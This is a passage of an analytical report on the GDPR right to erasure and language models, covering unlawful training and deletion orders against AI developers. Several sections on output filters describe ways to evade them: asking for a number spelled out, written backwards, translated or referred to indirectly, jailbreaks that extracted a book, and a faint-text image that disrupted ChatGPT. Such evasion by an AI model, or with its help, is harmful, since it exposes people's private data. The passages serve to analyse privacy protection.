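Approximate methods have other side effects. Bogen and colleagues warn that suppressing one set of facts can change a model's answers about seemingly unrelated ones. Grasshoff and colleagues write that performance can deteriorate exponentially as deletions accumulate, and that the damage may be worse for some groups of people than for others.

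### Proof of deletion

Dora may reasonably ask for proof that the developer has erased her data. The weights can't prove it because, as Thudi and colleagues showed, different training data can lead to the same weights. For the same reason, Bourtoule and colleagues define unlearning by the procedure rather than by the resulting weights. With SISA, the evidence is the training procedure, which guarantees erasure if the developer has implemented it correctly. An auditor could check which shard held Dora's page, which stored weights the retraining started from, and whether the retraining took place. But Bourtoule and colleagues' definition assumes that the company is honest, and a dishonest one could falsify records or keep the old model.

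Approximate methods are even harder to check, and Grasshoff and colleagues found no standard way to do so. A successful extraction attempt proves that the data are still in the model, but a failed one proves little, as the experiments with brief retraining showed. For a certified method, the auditor would have to check the assumptions behind the certificate as well as the calculation. Because the controller has to demonstrate compliance, the lack of a reliable test is primarily the controller's problem.

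### Whether Article 17 requires retraining

In *Algorithms that forget*, Juliussen, Rui and Johansen (2023) consider full retraining the only method with a proven guarantee. They infer, in a passage that Grasshoff and colleagues quote, that "the request for full model retraining has a legal basis in Art. 17". Their premise is too broad, since SISA is also exact and certified methods offer a weaker proof, but it is close to the truth for a large language model already in use. The wording of the GDPR also supports their conclusion, because Article 17(1) contains no exception for cost.

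CNIL agrees that retraining is the most effective remedy but accepts that its cost can justify a refusal. In its view, a controller has to weigh the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could do against the feasibility and the computational, environmental, human and financial cost of the remedy. It gives two examples:

- A language model trained on many public sources correctly states the functions of certain public figures. One of them asks to be erased. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse.
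- An insurance model trained on real cases reveals the financial settlement of one person's claim. That person did not object to the use of their data beforehand. The developer must in principle offer a solution all the same.

CNIL's reasoning is weakest in its legal basis. CNIL says that the right to erasure essentially results from the right to object, which involves weighing the person's interests against the controller's. But an objection is only one of the six grounds for erasure in Article 17. If a developer collected someone's data unlawfully, or the person has withdrawn consent, the article provides for no such weighing, and it is not obvious why the developer's costs should count. In these cases, the text better supports Juliussen and colleagues. Grasshoff and colleagues, however, point to the freedom to conduct a business, which the GDPR's preamble recognises. Retraining a large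 model for every successful request would leave little of that freedom.

Part of the conflict goes away if developers can collect requests and retrain periodically, which CNIL allows. The GDPR gives them one month to respond, or up to three if requests are complex or numerous. If the next training run comes later than that, CNIL suggests filtering the model's outputs in the meantime. A developer that already trains a new model every few months could leave out the data of everyone who has asked, at little extra cost. It would also have to get its customers to switch to the new model, and CNIL recommends contracts that require them to use an up-to-date version.

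Many companies do not retrain existing models for individual requests. An IAPP article defends this practice as "the most honest answer", but concedes that no enforcement case has tested it. Hutson and colleagues argue that the remedy should depend on the seriousness of the violation. They recommend lighter methods for everyday safety and exact or certified methods for legally significant requests, partly because the latter leave a record that an auditor can examine.

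Bogen and colleagues ask what the person wants to achieve. Someone who never consented to training has reason to demand that their data be removed, and stopping the model from outputting it does not meet that demand. Someone who fears that strangers will get their phone number needs the model not to produce it, and retraining without their data does not guarantee this. The retrained model might generate the same digits from general patterns in phone numbers. It might also infer a person's health from records about similar people if a user supplies that person's age and address. No unlearning method prevents such inferences, because the information comes from other people's data and from the user.

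They also doubt that unlearning will ever achieve full legal compliance, and expect regulators to accept reasonable efforts. CNIL, however, treats refusing a request as justified only by the current state of the art, and warns developers that they may later have to grant requests they can now refuse.

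## Blocking outputs in place of deleting data

A developer that can't remove Dora's phone number from a model can still stop its chatbot from giving the number out. The usual way is an output filter, software that blocks or changes a model's answers without changing its weights. A filter costs far less than retraining, and the developer doesn't need to know which weights hold the number. European regulators already expect filters for some kinds of data, and EU member states want to make suppression a legal fallback for sensitive data that a developer can't delete.

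### How filters work

The software can check a user's question before the model receives it, or the model's answer before the user does. It can decide what to block in several ways:

- A block list contains particular names or numbers, and the software looks for them in the text.
- A pattern describes a form, such as ten digits in a row, so it catches phone numbers that nobody has listed.
- A classifier is a second model that estimates how likely a text is to disclose private information. The filter blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold.

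A block list protects only the people on it. A filter that blocks anything formatted like a phone number also protects people who haven't asked, but it blocks public numbers too, such as a local hospital's. A classifier can use context to distinguish private numbers from public ones, but it makes mistakes, and a threshold low enough to catch most private numbers will also block many harmless answers.

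Developers also train chatbots to refuse certain questions. This training changes the weights, but it too is meant to control what the model outputs rather than what it retains. The jailbreaks that recovered most of a *Harry Potter* book from a commercial chatbot got past safeguards of this general kind.

### Ways past a filter

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested a filter that prevented word-for-word copying by making the model choose a different token whenever the next one would have completed a sequence from the training data. The model still reproduced memorised passages with small changes, especially when prompted for them in another style, such as capital letters.

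A phone number is easier to disguise than a passage of prose. A user can ask for the number spelled out, backwards or in Hindi, and a filter that looks for its ten digits in order will miss it. A user can also ask for the number of Emil's wife, so that Dora's name appears in neither the question nor the answer. A determined user can keep trying until the filter misses a leak.

Someone who has downloaded the weights doesn't need any of these tricks, because the filter is a separate program that they can leave out when they run the model. Meta offers filtering software for its Llama models, but has no practical way to make everyone use it.

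A block list also creates a new record of the person it protects. To suppress Dora's number, the company has to store her name, her number or both, even though she asked it to forget her. It could store a hash instead, which is a code calculated from the number that nobody can directly turn back into the number. But there are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, so anyone who obtains the list can calculate the code for each of them and look for a match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Hashing also makes the filter easier to evade, because writing the number even slightly differently produces a completely different code. The GDPR doesn't rule out such a list, since a controller may keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation.

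### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer. They soon found that other names had the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley and Guido Scorza. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery. ChatGPT had also falsely reported that Turley, an American law professor, had been accused of sexual harassment. Scorza was a board member of Italy's data-protection authority. OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write that name again.

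Developers who used the same models through OpenAI's programming interface could get the names, which suggests that the block was in the software around ChatGPT and not in the weights. The block stopped true statements about the mayor as well as false ones, and it affected everyone else called Brian Hood. Outsiders could also use it to disrupt the chatbot. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, showed that a picture containing the name David Mayer in faint letters could interrupt a conversation.

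OpenAI had not published its list, but anyone could find out who was on it by trying names. News reports then repeated the old accusations to explain the refusals. A block can therefore reveal that someone has complained, much as comparing two versions of a model can reveal whose data a developer has deleted.

A narrower filter would block only statements about the right Brian Hood, but it would need details such as his job or home town to recognise him, and an answer may not contain them. CNIL recommends general rules that limit personal data in a model's outputs, rather than just a list of people who have exercised their rights. A chatbot can avoid refusing questions about everyone who shares a name by answering from a web search, as ChatGPT now does when someone asks about Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

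### What the Court required of search engines

The question of whether the law can protect people by making information harder to find, without deleting it, had already arisen over search engines. In 1998 a Spanish newspaper published notices of a property auction to recover social-security debts from Mario Costeja González. More than ten years later, a Google search for his name still led to them. Spain's data-protection authority let the newspaper keep the notices online, because it had published them lawfully, but told Google to remove the links.

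In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU Court of Justice held that a search engine operator is responsible for its own processing. A search for someone's name produces a structured overview of that person's life, which is a separate and often greater intrusion than an old newspaper page. The operator may therefore have to remove a link from the results for a name even if the page itself is lawful and stays online. The person's rights normally prevail over the operator's commercial interest, but this may differ for someone with a role in public life.

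*GC and Others* (2019) dealt with sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions, which the GDPR generally prohibits anyone from processing. Four people had asked Google to delist pages about, among other things, politics, religion and criminal proceedings. No search engine can check every page for such data before indexing it. The Court held that the prohibition applies to search engines, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The operator has to check a link when the person concerned asks, and must normally remove it unless keeping it is strictly necessary for the public's freedom of information. If a link to a page about old criminal proceedings stays, the operator has to arrange the results so that the person's current legal position comes first. The Court thus accepted a change to the search results that left the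 outdated page itself unchanged.

Delisting is a form of output control. The page stays in the search engine's index, and the link still appears for searches that don't include the person's name. But the pages in these cases belonged to publishers, who may have their own right to keep them online. A model's weights belong to its developer, so the cases give weaker support to a company that wants to keep its own copy of someone's data.

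### The EDPB's draft on web scraping

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, adopted for public consultation on 7 July 2026, borrow from *GC and Others*. In paragraph 60, the EDPB acknowledges that, with current technology, "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training, and it counts this against developers. Most developers rely on legitimate interest, a legal basis that permits processing without consent unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh the company's. The greater the effect on those people, the harder it is to use this basis.

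Developers can improve the balance with additional safeguards, such as those listed in paragraph 66. They can leave out pages that require a login, let people opt out before collection begins, replace names with placeholders, or remove duplicates to reduce memorisation. Most of these measures keep data out of the model. The EDPB would not let a company rely on legitimate interest if it collected voice recordings to build a voice generator and took no additional measures to protect the data or limit misuse. It would generally accept a text model whose developer used only material that people had clearly made public, limited memorisation, restricted problematic outputs and helped people exercise their rights.

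Sensitive data needs a further exception to the general prohibition, and a developer that collects web pages in bulk may not know what it has until afterwards. Paragraphs 70 to 73 allow it to invoke *GC and Others* case by case if:

- its processing is relevantly similar to a search engine's;
- it collects sensitive data only incidentally and never on purpose;
- it can hardly tell whether and how much sensitive data it is collecting, and so cannot prevent this;
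- it does what it can to prevent the data from spreading.

The EDPB stresses that this is no general exemption. Paragraph 74 sets out duties at each stage. Before collection, the developer should exclude sources likely to contain sensitive data. Afterwards, it should delete any such data from its datasets as soon as it identifies them, including when someone sends a plausible request. During development, it should make the model resistant to extraction and add output filters. Once the system is in use, the company running it should constantly monitor the answers and act immediately if sensitive data appears, for instance by strengthening the filters or restricting certain prompts.

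Developers must therefore use filters now, while the EDPB wants them to consider unlearning "in the longer term". Unlearning may become an alternative to filters or retraining if it can one day guarantee the deletion of specific data, but no practical method can yet do this for large language models. Under paragraphs 75 to 77, developers have to test regularly whether their measures work, be able to demonstrate this, and adopt better techniques as they appear.

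The duty to filter in paragraph 74 covers only sensitive data. Dora's phone number isn't in that category, so for her the filter is just one safeguard that may count in the developer's favour. The draft gives little guidance on who should run the filters once a developer has published its weights. A company that builds the weights into a product can monitor that product's outputs, but neither the company nor the developer can monitor a copy that someone else runs on their own computer.

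### Whether a filter is comparable to delisting

Privacy World, a blog by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, objects that the EDPB has borrowed the flexibility of *GC and Others* without its justification, which was that a search engine can undo the harm to one person by removing a link, and that person can verify the result. A filter leaves the data in the weights and only keeps it out of the outputs. On this view, filters do not reduce the intrusion at all, and a balancing test that counts them in the developer's favor measures the developer's effort instead of the effect on people. Privacy World expects compliance to become a matter of keeping a good record of diligence.

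The blog overstates the contrast in one respect, because delisting also leaves the page in the index. Its point about verification is stronger. Costeja González could check whether the link was gone by searching for his name. Dora can ask a chatbot for her number, but she can't try every wording and language someone else might use, and the same question may get a different answer next time.

*Privacy World* also overstates the EDPB's admission. According to the blog, the EDPB accepts that personal data "cannot really be deleted" from a trained model, but the EDPB wrote that the data cannot be "easily" deleted and mentioned retraining as an option. A developer that could delete the data at great expense still has to justify not doing so, whereas if deletion were impossible, it would only have to justify training on the data.

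### The case for suppression

Most of the harm people fear from a model comes from disclosure. If strangers can't get Dora's number from a chatbot, the chatbot can't help them call her, even if its weights contain the number. This argument has some legal support, since CNIL accepts that a well-protected system may fall outside the GDPR even if the model inside it is covered.

A filter can also block outputs that erasing a person's own records might not prevent, such as the invented claim that Holmen was convicted of murder, or an inference from other people's data. It doesn't damage the model's knowledge of anyone else. The company can also lift the filter if circumstances change, for example if Dora runs for office and voters have a legitimate interest in her record.

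This argument is convincing for a chatbot that one company controls, provided the company maintains the filter in every product and nobody steals the weights. But a filter doesn't help someone who objects to their data being used at all, and it doesn't prevent harm that occurs without disclosure. Suppose an employer uses a language model to rank job applicants, and the model has memorised that Dora was once seriously ill. The model might rank her lower because of the illness without mentioning it, so the filter would have nothing to block.

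### Sensitive data under the Digital Omnibus

The GDPR has no specific exception for sensitive data that ends up in a model by accident, so the EDPB has to reason by analogy with search engines. The proposed Digital Omnibus would add one. The Commission's text, quoted in part by the Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026), would let a company process such data when developing or operating an AI system or model, provided it first took measures to avoid collecting the data.

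Under a recital in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (February 2026), a company that identifies sensitive data it failed to keep out must remove them. If that would take disproportionate effort, notably because the model has memorised the data and would need "re-engineering", the company must instead protect them from being disclosed or "used to infer outputs".

Removal from a large language model would nearly always meet that description, so suppression would become the normal remedy. EDRi (2026) objects to letting sensitive data stay in AI systems on this ground. Taken literally, though, the fallback requires more than a filter. If no one may use Dora's illness to produce outputs, it must not affect her ranking as a job applicant either, and a developer could hardly prove it had no effect without something close to unlearning.

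Member states narrowed the exception during 2026. The Council of the EU's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), limits it to "incidental and residual" processing, in line with the advice of the EU's data-protection bodies. A revised draft from the Cypriot presidency excluded data that users enter in prompts, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. Where erasure was impossible or disproportionate, that draft required protection against "any further processing". If the data is spread across the model's weights, this requirement is hard to reconcile with running the model at all.

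According to Cornelißen, the member states' October position allows suppression only where deletion is technically impossible, and the company must then also keep the data away from third parties. Retraining a large model is technically possible for a developer that still has the training data, though the cost is usually disproportionate. A strict test of impossibility would therefore leave far less room for filters than the Commission's text.

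The exception would leave Article 17 in place. Incidental processing of sensitive data would no longer be unlawful under the general prohibition, but a person could still object to the processing and seek erasure on that ground. The fallback would not cover ordinary personal data, so a developer might have an express rule that lets it suppress Dora's diagnosis but no such rule for her phone number.

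### The definition of personal data

The Commission also proposed changing the rules so that information would not count as personal data for a company that lacked means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person. If the company passed the information to someone who had such means, it would become personal data only for the recipient. A business using a model through an interface could have argued that, for it, the weights contained no personal data. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation are stricter, since they can treat information passed on in this way as personal data for the original holder too.

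The member states rejected the change in February and maintained that position in October, according to White. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, had also opposed it. A new Article 25a keeps part of the idea for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and someone else holds the key. Cornelißen reports that such data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify anyone, but would become personal again if that party passed them to someone who can. This rule is easier to apply to a training set with coded names than to a model, which has no separate key and may output the data in response to a name in the prompt.

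*Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), Lawgent's summary of a paper by the law professor Douwe Korff, reports that he welcomes the withdrawal of the Commission's definition but warns that attempts to revive it continue. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the Council has moved too much out of the law and left its meaning to regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary.

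### The Council vote and what followed

The member states had expected to agree in June, but a group led by Germany asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final position in October. According to Cornelißen, Germany objected mainly that the text protected trade secrets too weakly.

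The October text also restored an article that the April draft had dropped, which states that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The April note had called such an article unnecessary, since authorities already accept this basis, and out of place in a technology-neutral law. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the new version, Article 88bis, "digital expropriation" and objects that its safeguards only repeat existing duties. Cornelißen reads it more narrowly, because companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. If noyb's reading prevailed, people would find it harder to demand erasure on the ground that training on their data was unlawful, and would depend more on their right to object.

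LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), a joint appeal that the French human-rights league published on 19 November, urges lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification. Parliament decides next, and its political groups must agree on a position before negotiations with the Council can begin. In early October they still disagreed widely, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

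## What regulators and courts have ordered

An authority that can't find one person's data in a model can still order the company to delete the whole model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law in the United States, has obtained several such orders since 2021. European authorities have a similar power under the GDPR. But in their best-known cases against AI companies, they have stopped training, obtained opt-outs or imposed fines, without ordering the companies to delete or change existing weights.

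### Model deletion in the United States

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had promised to use face recognition only for people who switched it on, but activated it for everyone outside three US states and the EU, with no way to turn it off. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. A settlement finalised in 2021 required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' uploads. According to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*, the app was defunct by then and the company was running a facial-recognition business called Paravision. The models were therefore probably worth more to it than the photos.

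The next case concerned Kurbo, a weight-management programme for children owned by WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. The FTC accused WW and Kurbo of collecting children's data without their parents' permission. The companies agreed to pay $1.5 million and to destroy any models "developed in whole or in part" from that data, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children’s Personal Information* (2022). A court approved the order on 3 March 2022, the FTC reports. That wording sets no minimum amount of data, so read literally, it could require a model's destruction even if only one child's record was used to develop it.

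In 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition because it had deployed the technology without reasonable safeguards. Hutson and colleagues cite the case as an example of both restricting what a company may do with a system and making it delete the associated models. The FTC's main complaint was about how Rite Aid had used the technology, whereas the two earlier cases were about how the companies had obtained their data.

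All three orders covered the models themselves, and nobody first had to work out what the weights had memorised. Everalbum also had to document the deletion, and Kurbo had to report regularly on its compliance. An auditor can check more easily whether a company still has a file than whether unlearning has worked, although neither check would detect a hidden copy. The companies had agreed to these terms, so the cases are weak evidence of whether a court would impose deletion on a developer that fought it. None of the companies developed large language models.

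Mintz (2024) reports that an FTC official called this remedy, also known as algorithmic disgorgement, a "significant part" of the agency's AI enforcement strategy. Its future has been less certain since the agency's leadership changed. In March 2026 the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid, which it had accused of violating its own privacy policy by giving an unrelated company access to nearly three million users' photos. OkCupid's founders had invested in that company, and the site placed no contractual limits on its use of the photos. The settlement forbids OkCupid to misrepresent its privacy practices but requires neither payment nor deletion, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. On the day of the settlement, the FTC's Mark Meador said that all options remained open but that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem".

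The recipient, a facial-recognition company called Clarifai, deleted the photos anyway. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), the company certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April 2026 and said it had also deleted the models trained on the photos. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and no order required it to delete the models, but it had received the photos in 2014 and had twelve years to benefit from them.

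### Italy's measures against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The ban followed a data breach. The Garante suspended it on 11 April and ordered several measures, including a public information campaign. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age checks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). But an opt-out only keeps data out of later training and removes nothing from a model already trained on it.

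In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month campaign in the Italian media. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had not shown that it had identified a legal basis for training before it began processing personal data. Unlawful processing is one of the six grounds for erasure in Article 17, but the Garante did not order OpenAI to delete or retrain any model.

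On 18 March 2026, the court in Rome (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) annulled the decision on jurisdictional grounds unrelated to AI. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company active across the EU answers mainly to one lead authority, in the country where it has its main or only establishment. The Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened its penalty proceedings.

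The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date, and had sent Ireland only the files on continuing ones. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. Relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion, it held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision. It added that whether a violation has ended is a question about the merits, which a court can consider only after settling which authority is competent.

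According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order*, the judge considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds. The ruling therefore does not show that OpenAI trained ChatGPT lawfully. Before the court published its reasons, the Cross-Border Data Forum wrote that the annulled decision was the only final one in Europe about ChatGPT's launch period, and that the Garante could still appeal. Ireland's authority, which also has noyb's complaints, is now responsible for deciding such questions.

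The Garante has also fined the chatbot company Character.AI €158,000 for violations in its handling of data, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*. It maintains a ban on the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the Cross-Border Data Forum considers that ban the most visible result of European enforcement. But DeepSeek publishes its weights, and a ban on its service doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

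### Ireland, X and Meta

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In 2024 the social network X was using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. Kelly and O'Shea report that X had turned this on by default and added an opt-out only later. X relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis, but complainants argued that its privacy policy did not make clear that this basis covered AI training.

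In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission urgently applied to the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on users' posts. X agreed to suspend its use of the posts permanently, and the case ended in September. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead authority had used such powers against AI training before. The agreement kept the posts out of later versions of Grok, but ending the use of data does not by itself remove what an existing model has learned from it.

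In March 2024, before any training on the data in question, Meta told the Data Protection Commission that it planned to train a language model on public content from adults on Facebook and Instagram, according to the *DPC statement on Meta AI*. The Commission raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan in June. Meta went ahead in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better way to object, output filters and steps to remove identifying details. Litigation in Cologne did not prevent the training. During that litigation, the Hamburg authority gave up its view that weights contain no personal data.

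The pause gave people a chance to object before their posts had affected any weights, which no later order can easily provide. In its review of its AI supervision from 2021 to 2025, published in September 2026, the Data Protection Commission favours this kind of early intervention. It describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which it tries to influence a product's design before the company starts processing data. The Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) also presents the regulation of AI training as continuing work with the companies and other European authorities. Early supervision can prevent the hardest problems with erasure, but it does little for someone whose data is already in a model.

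The Commission also opened a formal inquiry on 17 February 2026 after reports that people could prompt Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, according to the Law Society Gazette's *DPC launches probe into X's Grok images* (2026). GRC Report's *Ireland Steps Into Expanding European Probe of Grok & AI-Generated Harm* (2026) lists lawfulness, data protection by design and impact assessments among the issues. The harm in this case comes from the images Grok produces, and X could reduce it by restricting prompts or outputs without changing the weights.

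### When unlawful training affects later use

Ordinary erasure is the most frequent subject of authorities' final decisions under the one-stop-shop rule, with more than 500 in the public register. For the EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), 32 authorities collected answers from 764 controllers about how they handle erasure. The EDPB rated overall compliance as average and listed seven recurring problems, including poor staff training and difficulty deleting data from back-ups. None of the seven is about trained models. The most relevant is that some controllers respond to erasure requests by anonymising the data with ineffective methods. A developer that declares its weights anonymous without testing them would risk the same mistake.

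In Opinion 28/2024, its guidance on AI models, the EDPB also considered what should happen if a developer has trained a model without a legal basis. An authority may impose a fine, limit the processing for a time, or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, it may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. It has to consider whether this is proportionate, given the risk to people, the gravity of the violation, the amount of data, and technical and financial feasibility. It may also consider whether the developer could remedy the violation in another way, such as by retraining the model.

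Whether someone may go on using the model depends mainly on what it retains and who is using it. The EDPB describes three situations:

- The developer uses its own model, which retains personal data. If an authority orders it to delete the unlawfully processed data, it can't keep using that data in a chatbot. Without such an order, the authority decides case by case. If the developer relies on legitimate interest to run the chatbot, the unlawful training counts against it.
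- Another company uses the model, which retains personal data. That company has to check whether the developer trained it lawfully, for example whether the data came from a leak or a court has found a violation. The greater the risk to people, the more thorough the check should be.
- The developer has made the model anonymous. The GDPR then doesn't apply to running it, so the unlawful training does not affect later use. Any new personal data, such as what users type, still needs its own legal basis.

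In the second situation, a company cannot rely alone on the declaration of conformity that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, although an authority may take it into account. National law may add further limits. The EDPB cites a provision in Italy's data-protection code that forbids using unlawfully processed data.

The third situation shows how far the European approach differs from the American one. Everalbum had to delete its models regardless of what data they retained, so it could not keep profiting from photos it had misused. Under the EDPB's approach, a developer could train a model unlawfully, prove that nobody can recover personal data from it, and keep selling it. An authority could still penalise the original training, and the EDPB does not rule out an order to erase even an anonymous model. But the risk to individuals would be a weaker justification for such an order,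 because the model no longer holds their data. The question will seldom arise for large language models, because few are likely to count as anonymous.

### A deletion order in the supply chain

Suppose an authority orders company A to delete a language model that contains Dora's phone number. Company B has already copied the model and trained its copy further to answer customers' questions. A hobbyist has merged B's model with another one and published the result, which a school now runs on its own computers. If A deletes its weights, the models held by B, the hobbyist and the school don't change. The further training and the merging may have weakened what the original had memorised, but Dora's number could still be in all three.

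Grasshoff and colleagues call such derivatives "models in the dark". Companies usually know only the participants next to them in the supply chain, so A may know about B, but A and the school may not know about each other. If Dora complains to the school, it can delete its copy of the model, but the models that copy was derived from will still contain her number.

If A has to erase only Dora's data instead of the whole model, its duties towards the others depend on how it distributes the model:

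| Distribution | Duty after an erasure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Online service only | Update A's own copy | Removing the data from the weights |
| Weights supplied to selected companies | Inform each recipient, unless this is impossible or disproportionate (Article 19) | Sending large files and replacing old versions |
| Weights published for download | Take reasonable steps to inform other controllers (Article 17(2)) | Finding out who has a copy |

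The burden may be acceptable for selected recipients. Developers usually distribute language models with 16 bits per weight, so a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes, and sending a new version to 1,000 customers would mean transferring 16 terabytes. Informing every recipient of published weights is nearly impossible. Grasshoff and colleagues cite Meta's announcement that its Llama models had passed a billion downloads. They also point out that Article 17(2) covers only erasure. If A corrects Dora's date of birth in a published model, no equivalent rule requires A to tell other controllers.

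Grasshoff and colleagues suggest building an update mechanism into published models, like the one in ordinary software. But A could hardly make people use it, and a new version of A's model would not automatically change B's. B would have to repeat its training from the new weights, and the hobbyist would have to merge the models again. B could instead try to remove the number from its existing model, but a method that worked on A's weights might fail on B's. Updates would also let more people compare the old and new versions, which could expose what A removed.

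In the EDPB's second situation, B has a reason to act because it must check how A trained the model and would find it hard to ignore a public ruling against A. This doesn't help much with the school, which doesn't know that its model was derived from A's. The OkCupid case was much simpler because the photos had gone directly to one known company. If a Clarifai customer had obtained a copy of the models before Clarifai deleted them, the deletion would not have removed that copy.

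### Whether deleting a whole model is proportionate

Hutson and colleagues report the legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend's argument that deleting a model can be grossly disproportionate if only a little of its training data was unlawful. He thinks authorities should consider how blameworthy the company was, how much the data contributed to the model and whether a milder remedy would do. By these criteria, the case for deletion was strong against Everalbum, which had misled the people whose photos it used to build its models. It would be much weaker against a language-model developer that had trained on a billion lawfully collected pages and 10,000 stolen medical records. The records are very sensitive, but they are only one document in 100,000, and the developer could delete them and retrain.

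Retraining also costs most of what the developer originally spent on computing, so in practice the two orders differ mainly in whether the developer may keep using the old model until the new one is ready. If the model was trained on stolen medical records, an authority would have good reason to forbid this, or at least to require output filters and restricted access in the meantime.

If the legal basis for all the training data is in doubt, as the Garante found with ChatGPT, there is no small unlawful part to remove. If the developer's violation was failing to identify a legal basis in time, and an authority later accepts legitimate interest for the same data, deleting the model and retraining it could produce almost the same model at enormous cost. A fine is a better response to that kind of violation. If no legal basis could ever justify collecting the data, a fine alone would let the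 developer keep what it gained, and deletion is much easier to defend.

Courts may closely examine orders to destroy a model. Days before the Rome ruling, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million GDPR fine against Amazon. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the court largely upheld the findings of violations but found that the authority had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. An authority that orders a company to destroy a model worth far more than that fine should expect to explain why a milder measure would not work.

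Article 17 entitles Dora only to the erasure of her own data, so deleting a whole model at her request would usually go much further than the right requires, when retraining it without her pages would be enough. But if the model is essentially about her, such as a voice generator that a company trained on recordings of her without her consent, deleting the weights is the obvious remedy because they hold little of value apart from her voice.

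An authority might reject deletion of an unlawfully trained model as disproportionate and only fine the developer, because the EDPB lets it consider financial feasibility when it chooses a corrective measure. Article 17(1) does not mention cost, so Dora could still demand that the developer erase her data from the weights. Everyone else whose data the developer had processed unlawfully could do the same, and if enough of them did, the developer would have to retrain the model on the remaining data.

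## How training methods could make the rights workable

A developer that plans for erasure requests before training has options besides the retraining, approximate methods and filters available afterwards. It can reduce the trace that any one person's data leaves in the weights, so there is less to find, correct or erase. It can also separate what the model learns from different sources, so that it can later remove one source without retraining on the others.

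### Filtering and deduplication

The simplest way to keep Dora's phone number out of the weights is to delete it from the training text. In its draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB recommends filters that recognise personal data by its format, such as phone and social-security numbers. It also tells developers to skip websites that use technical signals to refuse scrapers. Some developers already filter. Google removed certain personal information from the text it used to train its Gemma 2 models, according to its technical report *VaultGemma* (2025).

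A format filter can find a phone number but misses a sentence in which a colleague mentions Dora's illness. Filters that judge meaning make many mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a filter for dangerous biology that caught 98% of the unwanted text, but only 44% of what it flagged was dangerous, and using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data.

Deduplication removes repeated copies of a text. This reduces memorisation, because models reproduce repeated text much more readily, and nobody has to decide which text is personal. But developers often repeat good sources on purpose. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained models with 360 million weights on web text and a small number of children's stories. The model trained on each story once was worse at predicting new stories than the one trained on the stories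 repeatedly.

Deduplication also compares texts, so it can miss repeated information about a person. If fifty pages each give Dora's number in a different sentence, a developer that compares whole pages will find no duplicates and keep all fifty.

### Goldfish loss

The goldfish loss, which Hans, Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes it harder for a model to learn a passage word for word. The Swiss open model Apertus uses it. The model still reads every token, but the loss ignores some of them:

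loss = −Σ *m*_t × log P(token *t* | the tokens before it) / Σ *m*_t

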